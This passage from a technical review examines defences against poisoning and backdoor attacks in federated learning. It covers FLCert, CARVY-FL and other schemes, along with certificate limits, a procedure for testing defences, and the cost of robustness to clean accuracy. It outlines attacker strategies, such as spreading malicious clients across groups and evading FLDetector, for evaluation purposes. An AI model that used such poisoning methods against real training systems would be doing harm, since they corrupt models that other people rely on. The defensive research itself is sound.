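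FLCert's advantage is smaller against actual attacks. A single global model was usually at least as accurate as FLCert when few clients were malicious, and FLCert became more accurate than the single model only as the number of malicious clients grew. With FLTrust, which uses trusted data, the single model withstood the tested attacks as well as FLCert did.

### More models, less data for each

A unanimous vote of $N$ models is safe against about $N/2$ malicious clients, so more groups give more protection. But each group then has fewer clients and less training data. With 500 groups, the 60,000 digit images come to only 120 per model. Each model makes more mistakes, which lowers clean accuracy and makes the votes closer. Small groups also limit the choice of aggregation rule, since Krum, the median and the trimmed mean don't work for groups of two. When Cao and colleagues used groups of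 about five, Krum gave the lowest certified accuracy because it keeps only one client's model.

With non-overlapping groups, each client still trains only one model, and a model for a small group needs fewer rounds. Cao and colleagues compared 1,000 rounds of ordinary training, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round, to 100 rounds in which all the clients of a group took part. Both require the same amount of work from each client, and the 100 rounds gave a certified accuracy of 73%, one percentage point below the best they could reach with longer training. Overlapping groups require more work, since each client trains a model for every group it belongs to. In the 2021 test on digits, each client belonged to five groups on average.

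### Groups that resemble the whole population

Hashing ignores what data the clients have, so a group may lack some kinds of data entirely. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, form groups that are as varied as possible:

1. Each client trains the same starting model once through its own data and sends the update. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers and sorts the clients into clusters with similar updates, which should have similar data.
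2. The server shuffles each cluster and forms a group by taking one client from each. It repeats this until no clients are left, so the number of groups equals the size of the largest cluster.
3. Each group trains its own model with SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects for clients pulling the model in different directions.
4. The models vote on each input.

Nakada and colleagues tested CARVY-FL on handwritten digits and clothing images, using an extreme split in which each of the 100 clients had images from only two of the ten classes. Twenty clients had the digits 0 and 1, another 20 had 2 and 3, and so on. A group with one client of each kind therefore has images of all ten digits. A random group of five has no client with a given digit about a third of the time, so six or seven of 20 models are trained without any 7s, for instance. If 14 models classify a 7 correctly and the other six all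 predict the same wrong digit, the result of the vote is safe against only three or four malicious clients.

The experiments compared CARVY-FL with FLCert, a version of FLCert that groups similar clients, and a single global model. All four used SCAFFOLD for training. The table shows the largest number of malicious clients at which certified accuracy on digits stayed above each level, with 50 images per client.

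| Certified accuracy above | CARVY-FL | FLCert |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 |

With 20 models, nine is almost the highest number possible, so on most images nearly all the models must have chosen the right digit. With no malicious clients, both methods were about 90% accurate, so the varied groups widened the winning margin without improving accuracy. Grouping similar clients together gave only 27% accuracy, because each model could recognize just two digits.

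Results on clothing images were similar but less stable. In one of the ten runs with 50 images per client and one of the ten with 500, the server merged clients with different data into one cluster and formed 25 groups. Certified accuracy fell in those runs but stayed higher than FLCert's.

Nakada and colleagues also varied the number of groups, with 500 digit images per client. The next table shows certified accuracy summed over all numbers of malicious clients (the area under the curve), so a higher number means more protection overall.

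| Groups | CARVY-FL | FLCert | Similar clients together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 230 | 221 | 10 |
| 10 | 419 | 335 | 11 |
| 20 | **853** | **413** | 12 |
| 25 | 706 | 372 | 13 |
| 50 | 220 | 245 | 15 |
| 100 | 21 | 19 | 19 |

Protection peaks at 20 groups because that is the largest number for which every group can have all ten digits. With 25 groups of four clients, each model is trained on at most eight digits. Real clients rarely fall into five equal and completely separate kinds, so the gain is likely to be smaller in practice.

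The certificate is also weaker for CARVY-FL. Levine and Feizi require that an item's group depend only on that item, so that poisoning one item can't move others. FLCert meets this condition because it groups clients by fixed IDs, but CARVY-FL's clusters depend on all clients' updates. Suppose a malicious client imitates clients with other data, so that one cluster grows to 21 clients and the server forms 21 groups instead of 20. Because the server also shuffles the clusters, many honest clients may land in different groups, and a single malicious client may change many models. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can influence which cluster they join, but their certified accuracies assume fixed groups, so they hold only if every client behaves honestly until the groups are set.

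In tests with an actual backdoor attack on digits, CARVY-FL reduced the attack's success rate relative to FLCert by about 15% with six malicious clients and about 50% with eight, but it sometimes did worse than FLCert with 10 or 11. The malicious clients were spread over as many of CARVY-FL's groups as possible, so 10 of them controlled half of the models. Under FLCert's hashing, 10 malicious clients were in only 8.7 groups on average.

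### Letting clients choose among the group models during training

Mazetto and Zarpelão (2026), in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, combine voting on predictions with a choice by each client during training:

1. The server assigns clients at random to groups, which may overlap.
2. Every client trains a model on its own data, and the server averages the models within each group.
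3. Every client receives all the group models, tests them on its own data and continues training from the best one.
4. After the last round, each client runs all the group models on its inputs and uses the most common answer.

Mazetto and Zarpelão measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. The combination of groups, testing and voting did better than groups with only testing or only voting under all four attacks the researchers tried.

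Some of the results look too good, however. On digits, with 50 clients and groups of about three, the score stayed above 0.8 even when 90% of clients were malicious and sent all-zero models. At that rate, about 72% of random groups of three have no honest member. Those groups also produce all-zero models, which give the same answer for every image, so that answer should win nearly every vote. It is hard to see how the procedure as described could produce this result.

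In another test, malicious clients also picked the worst group model instead of the best, and performance was stable until about half of the clients were malicious. Mazetto and Zarpelão argue that an honest majority of clients is enough because the final prediction is decided by majority vote. But each vote comes from a model, not a client, and with groups of three, more than half of the models have a malicious contributor once about 21% of clients are malicious.

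The method has no certificate, and FLCert's can't apply to it because one malicious client can eventually affect every group as clients carry models from one group to another. A backdoored model could spread this way if it scores well on honest clients' data. All four attacks in the tests were meant to lower accuracy, so the tests don't show how likely a backdoored model is to spread.

### What the certificate leaves out

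A certificate applies to one prediction at a time. Counting the certified predictions in a test set gives a valid minimum for the number that withstand an attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* that this minimum can be far too low, because an attacker has to use the same poisoned models for every input. In this example, six models vote on two images. X and Y are wrong labels, and the right label wins ties.

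| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | right | right | right | X | X | Y |
| Image B | X | X | Y | right | right | right |

Suppose an attacker controls one model and can change the answer for image A only if it is model 1, 2 or 3, and the answer for image B only if it is model 4, 5 or 6. Neither answer is certified, but the attacker can't change both. Chen and colleagues compute the largest number of answers an attacker can change at once. Computing this for a large test set takes too long, so they split the set into small batches and add up the results, which gives a less exact but still valid guarantee.

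They also point out that a guarantee like this requires reproducible training. In federated learning, a phone that loses its connection can change its group's model and that model's vote, even when there is no attack.

More importantly, the certificate bounds the number of malicious clients it can tolerate, regardless of their share of all clients. With 500 models, 250 malicious clients in different groups control half of the votes, whether the system has 1,000 clients or a million. If fake clients are assigned to groups at random, about 350 are enough to reach 250 groups. An attacker who knows the hash function and can register freely needs even fewer, because they can discard IDs that fall into groups they already control.

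Counting votes also works only if models choose from a fixed set of options. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) applies FLCert's grouping to models that control a simulated system, such as a cart balancing a pole. If the possible actions are separate options, such as left and right, the models vote. If an action is a number, such as how hard to push, two models rarely give exactly the same number, so the system uses the geometric median of their outputs. If there are fewer malicious agents than half the number of groups, they can shift the action only by a limited amount.

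The biggest practical drawback comes after training, when somebody has to store all the models and run each one on every input. Cao and colleagues consider 500 models manageable and suggest compressing them and running them in parallel, which is easier on a server than on a phone.

The models could instead stay with the clients, and the server could ask each client for its prediction. But a malicious client can falsify every answer, however well its model was trained. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Each client returns a probability for every label, and the server combines these answers with a neural network trained on inputs that include false answers. The server also applies a trimmed mean to limit the effect of extreme answers. With four of 17 clients malicious, the lowest accuracy over five attacks was 68% on CIFAR-100, a set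 of photographs in 100 classes, compared with 47% for a network without these protections. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller, from 46% to 51%.

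## Testing a selection scheme and measuring its cost

The evaluations of these schemes use different data, attacks and numbers of malicious clients, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. To judge a scheme, a tester should run both it and federated averaging on the same data with the same amount of training, and then add one threat at a time.

### A test procedure

1. Run both methods with no malicious clients. The gap in clean accuracy is what the scheme costs on an ordinary day. The scheme has to keep the quorum, list size or other settings that it would use against a serious attack, or the test will hide the cost.
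2. Let malicious clients send poisoned updates but vote honestly. If accuracy falls, either the voters failed to recognise the bad candidates or there was no good one to choose. The tester can find out which by recording every candidate's accuracy.
3. Let them train honestly but cast poisoned votes. All the candidates are now clean, so any loss comes from the way the server counts votes. It will often appear as slow progress, because false votes can remove improved models.
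4. Combine the two, with malicious clients voting for the candidates they poisoned.
5. Insert a backdoor and measure how often the trigger works, along with clean accuracy. The tester also needs the trigger's success rate on a model trained without an attack, because some triggers fool clean models too.
6. Tell the attacker the selection rule. If accuracy is much lower than in step 4, the scheme was relying on the attacker's ignorance.
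7. Repeat all this with differing client data. If the scheme does badly even when every client is honest, it is probably treating unusual clients as malicious.
8. Repeat with several random seeds, to find out whether the scheme sometimes fails completely.

The results of steps 2 to 4 need to be read together. Suppose accuracy is 80% without an attack, 78% with poisoned updates alone, 77% with poisoned votes alone and 60% with both. If the two attacks acted independently, together they would lower accuracy by about 5 points. The actual drop is 20 points, so the false votes are probably protecting poisoned models that honest voters would have removed. Liu and colleagues always combined the two attacks, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from votes.

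An informed attacker's strategy in step 6 depends on the scheme. Against LiD-FL, for example, the attacker would split its votes so that the best candidate comes last.

Knowing how the defense works can help an attacker a lot. Khan and colleagues attacked FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its previous one and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. Their malicious clients computed the same prediction and added a harmful change about as large as an ordinary prediction error. In one test on handwritten digits, with 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector removed 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. It also missed every malicious client on the FEMNIST handwriting dataset, but that is weaker evidence that the new attack works, because FLDetector had already failed there against a standard attack once the researchers added slight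 noise to the images or labels.

Yue and colleagues point out that attackers may also change tactics during training, and that their share of the clients may rise and fall. The tester should therefore fix the scheme's settings before varying the attack.

The usual handful of random seeds is too few to detect rare failures. If one training run in ten fails completely, five runs will all succeed 59% of the time. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level, and it takes about 30 successes without a failure to bring that limit below 10%. An average can also hide a failure, as may have happened with LiD-FL under the LIE attack, so testers should publish the worst run as well as the mean.

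### The best model and the model in use

When a scheme ends with a list of models, the tester should report the best model's accuracy separately from that of the model people will use. Liu and colleagues report only the best model's accuracy. This is a reasonable check on their theorem, which guarantees only that the list contains a good model, but it is an upper limit on the accuracy users will get. If the list holds one model with 74% accuracy and another with 5%, the reported figure is 74%. A server that deployed one of them at random would get 39.5% on average, and a server that chose by a final vote would get 5% if malicious clients could swing the vote.

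Reporting the highest of several measurements also favours lucky ones, but luck should add less than a point here because the handwriting tests used about 4,000 test images in total.

LiD-FL's clients are supposed to choose from the list themselves, which a tester can simulate. Each honest client picks a model using its validation data, and the tester evaluates that model on separate test data. If the average result is close to 74%, clients can find the good model. If it is much lower, the list contains a good model but clients can't identify it. The result for the worst-off client also matters, because a client with little data is the most likely to choose badly.

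### Test choices that flatter a defence

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defence papers, found six common weaknesses in the tests, and ran experiments to see how much each weakness matters. Most of the experiments below used the trimmed mean as the defence, with 20% of clients malicious.

| Choice | Share of papers | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data (handwritten digits) | 30% | The attack did almost no damage on digits but cut accuracy by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
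| The same kind of data for every client | About 50% | On clothing images, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the skew grew |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | On digits, the attack cost 15 points over 2,000 slow rounds but 2 points over 50 rounds of federated averaging |
| Small systems only | 76% | With over 300,000 clients and under 2% malicious, the attack had no effect even on the plain mean |
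| Simple attacks | About 40% | On the most skewed clothing data, a stronger attack cut accuracy to 51% instead of 59% |
| Overall accuracy only | 96% | On FEMNIST, overall accuracy under attack was 66%, but most clients got less |

Some of these choices, such as slow training and small systems, can make the attack look stronger, so that a defence seems more useful than it would be in practice. The large system in the table trained a language model on Stack Overflow posts. The attack did serious damage there when 20% of clients were malicious, but an attacker would need to control about 60,000 devices to reach that share. If only overall accuracy matters, a server may not need a selection scheme against an attacker who controls far fewer.

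Overall accuracy is also misleading when some classes are much more common than others. Khan and colleagues gave one CIFAR-10 class 5,000 training images and the others 500 each. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% with balanced data. But accuracy averaged over the ten classes was only 27%, because the model did much worse on the rare ones.

Test results also depend on how the tester makes the clients' data differ. One popular method divides the clients into groups, one for each class, and gives each group extra examples of its class. Clients in a group then have almost the same mix, so a defence that looks for agreement can easily find it. Another method draws each client's mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which leaves fewer close matches and gives clients different amounts of data. At the strongest skew in the clothing tests, accuracy under the same attack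 was 75% with the first method and 59% with the second, although the two scales of skew aren't equivalent.

An advanced attack can be a weaker test than a simple one. Zhang and colleagues tested 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of skew. On CIFAR-10, random noise cut average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, about as much as an attack that optimises its updates to get past Krum. LIE, another advanced attack, cut it only to 70.1%, though on the digit dataset it cut accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%. They explain that LIE's standard formula produced too small a change on CIFAR-10, so a tester has to tune the attack for each dataset.

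Random noise isn't always a hard test either, since plain averaging withstood it well in several of Liu and colleagues' tests.

Tuning an attack is especially important when clients' data differ. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that LIE and Empire become much more effective once the attacker adjusts them to the wider spread of honest updates, and are then often more effective than attacks designed for such data. Zhang and colleagues found that almost no defence was robust in this setting, even against attacks without that adjustment. Against untargeted attacks, FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy and the next best defences about 66%. But FLTrust had trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which a real server may lack.

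Tests should include both corrupted training data and arbitrary updates. A client that corrupts only its data still follows the training procedure, which limits what it can send. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that arbitrary updates can harm a model's performance on new examples more than corrupted data can, even when both attacks are as strong as possible. Peng, Li and Ling show in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* that plain averaging can withstand false labels better than rules designed for robustness. A scheme tested only against flipped labels might therefore do well just because it behaves like averaging.

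Backdoors need their own measurement because they can have little effect on accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a standard backdoor worked 74.2% of the time but lowered average accuracy only from 71.2% to 69.7%. Zhang and colleagues also combine the two measurements into one score by adding the fraction of accuracy that the model keeps to the fraction of triggered images on which the backdoor fails. The maximum is 2, and the best defences reached about 1.75. But a model can score 1.75 by keeping all its accuracy with a backdoor that works 25% of the time, or by losing a quarter of its accuracy with a backdoor that never works, so a tester should report accuracy and the backdoor's success rate separately.

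### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Step 1 will usually reveal some loss, and part of it is unavoidable if the server receives only the clients' updates. Suppose 16 honest clients each send one number. Twelve send 0 and four send 1, so the correct average is 0.25. A rule that can withstand four malicious clients has to return 0, because the four 1s could all be false and the other twelve clients agree exactly. The rule therefore excludes four honest clients even though no client is malicious.

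In this example, the squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the honest numbers is 0.1875, so the error is one third of the variance. In general, if a rule can withstand $\hat f$ malicious clients out of $n$, its worst-case ratio when there are none is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-\hat f}.$$

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the more malicious clients a rule can withstand, the larger its worst-case error when every client is honest. They also proved similar limits on how well a model can train with such a rule.

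Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the result to cases where $f$ clients really are malicious and the rule can withstand $\hat f \ge f$. The ratio is then at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

The example above also explains this version. If some of the twelve clients that send 0 are malicious, the four 1s make up a larger share of the numbers from honest clients, so ignoring them causes a larger error. With four malicious clients among the 16, the ratio is at least 0.5 for a rule that can withstand exactly four and at least 1.4 for a rule that can withstand seven.

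Chen and colleagues also describe a rule whose error grows in the same way. It replaces each update with the average of its $n-\hat f$ nearest neighbours and then applies Krum. But their guarantee for this rule is 84 times the lower bound, so the formula is better for comparing settings than for predicting actual errors.

In the worst case, the average squared gradient stays at or above the same fraction multiplied by $G^2$, however long training runs. $G^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ, so this lower bound is zero if all the honest clients have the same data.

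The limits apply to a single rule that uses only the updates. A server with trusted data can use the mean when it scores well on that data and switch to a robust rule otherwise. This avoids most of the robust rule's drawbacks when the server doesn't need the protection.

### Guessing the number of malicious clients

A server usually has to set $\hat f$, the number of malicious clients it guards against, without knowing the true number $f$, and guessing too low can badly distort the result. Suppose the trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest of 16 values, but four clients send 1,000,000. One false value remains among the ten that the server averages and shifts the result by about 100,000. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge, which means that the loss grows without limit. Some rules avoid this mistake, such as the median, which has no $\hat f$ to set.

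Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. The malicious clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Malicious clients the server prepares for | None present, very mild skew | None present, strong skew | Four present, very mild skew | Four present, strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
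| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | **75.8** | **54.6** |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

A server that prepares for seven malicious clients when there are none loses about 2 points if clients have similar data and 22 if their data is strongly skewed. Underestimating the number by one is worse in both cases, since a server that prepares for three malicious clients and faces four loses 43 to 50 points compared with one that prepares for four.

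With strong skew, a server configured for four malicious clients was more accurate when they were present than when they weren't. This is probably because the trimmed mean always drops eight of the 16 values for each parameter. All eight come from honest clients when nobody attacks, but some are extreme noise during an attack.

These results also imply that, if only average accuracy matters, preparing for four malicious clients is better than using the plain mean when the chance of an attack by four clients is above about 3% with very mild skew, or about 28% with strong skew.

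Selection schemes can also suffer when the server misjudges how many clients are honest. In LiD-FL with a list of two, the best candidate needs 12 of 35 votes to guarantee its place, so a server that expects 14 honest clients can lose its best model if there are only 11. Being too cautious does less harm. If the server keeps five models when two would be enough, it sends twice as many models and the guaranteed share of useful rounds falls from 20% to 8%. However, longer lists didn't reduce accuracy in Liu and colleagues' tests.

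### Communication and other costs

In each round of LiD-FL with a list of two models, 35 clients each receive three candidates, which makes 105 model downloads. The client that trains also needs a model. Federated averaging with all 35 clients takes 35 downloads a round.

The difference in downloads grows when the theorem's lower bound on useful rounds is taken into account. With 40% of clients honest, the bound is one round in five, so each guaranteed useful round takes 525 downloads. With 20% honest and a list of five, the bound is one round in 25 and each round takes 210 downloads, so each guaranteed useful round takes 5,250.

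If a model is 10 megabytes, each client would download 45 gigabytes over the 1,500 rounds of the handwriting test. Clients could cut this by two thirds by storing the list of candidates, because only one candidate is new each round. But they would have to be online every round, which is realistic for hospitals but not for phones. With all 342,477 Stack Overflow users as voters, the server would have to send more than a million models per round. The server could poll a sample of users instead, but the sample might sometimes include too many malicious voters.

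The next table compares LiD-FL with other schemes. The fourth column shows how many models the server sends to clients. Where that number depends on a scheme's settings, we use those from the scheme's main tests.

| Scheme | Trusted data | Honest clients needed | Models sent per round | Clean-accuracy cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | No | All | One per training client | None | None under attack |
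| FedGreed | Yes | One | One per training client | Up to 1.5 points with mild skew | Average loss about as low as the best honest client's, or lower |
| LiD-FL | No | Any share, if the server knows a lower bound | 105 for voting, 1 for training | Not reported; 6 points behind the best other rule under random noise | A good model on the list, for strongly convex losses and clients with the same kind of data |
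| BaFFLe, clients only | No | More than half of the validators, all judging correctly | 220 for validation, plus one per training client | 0–3% of clean models rejected | Correct verdict under those conditions, with a majority quorum |
| CrowdGuard | No | More than half, with nearly identical ballots | 400 for validation, 20 for training | No clean models rejected on CIFAR-10 | Correct verdict if over half of the voters send the same correct ballot |
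| MixTailor | No | Enough for most rules in the pool to work | One per training client | About 1 point on digits, measured under attack | Progress on average if few enough rules fail |
| FLCert | No | Fewer malicious clients than half the winning margin | One per training client | Grows with the number of groups | Same label for each certified input |

BaFFLe's total of 220 models is 22 for each of ten validators, made up of the new model and 21 earlier ones. FLCert's figure leaves out its main overhead, which comes after training.

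The clean-accuracy column mixes different measurements. For example, BaFFLe wastes a round of training when it rejects a clean model, but this may not affect the final accuracy. Running step 1 of the test procedure would give comparable numbers. This should take little extra work for LiD-FL, because Liu and colleagues already ran it without attacks to choose their training settings.
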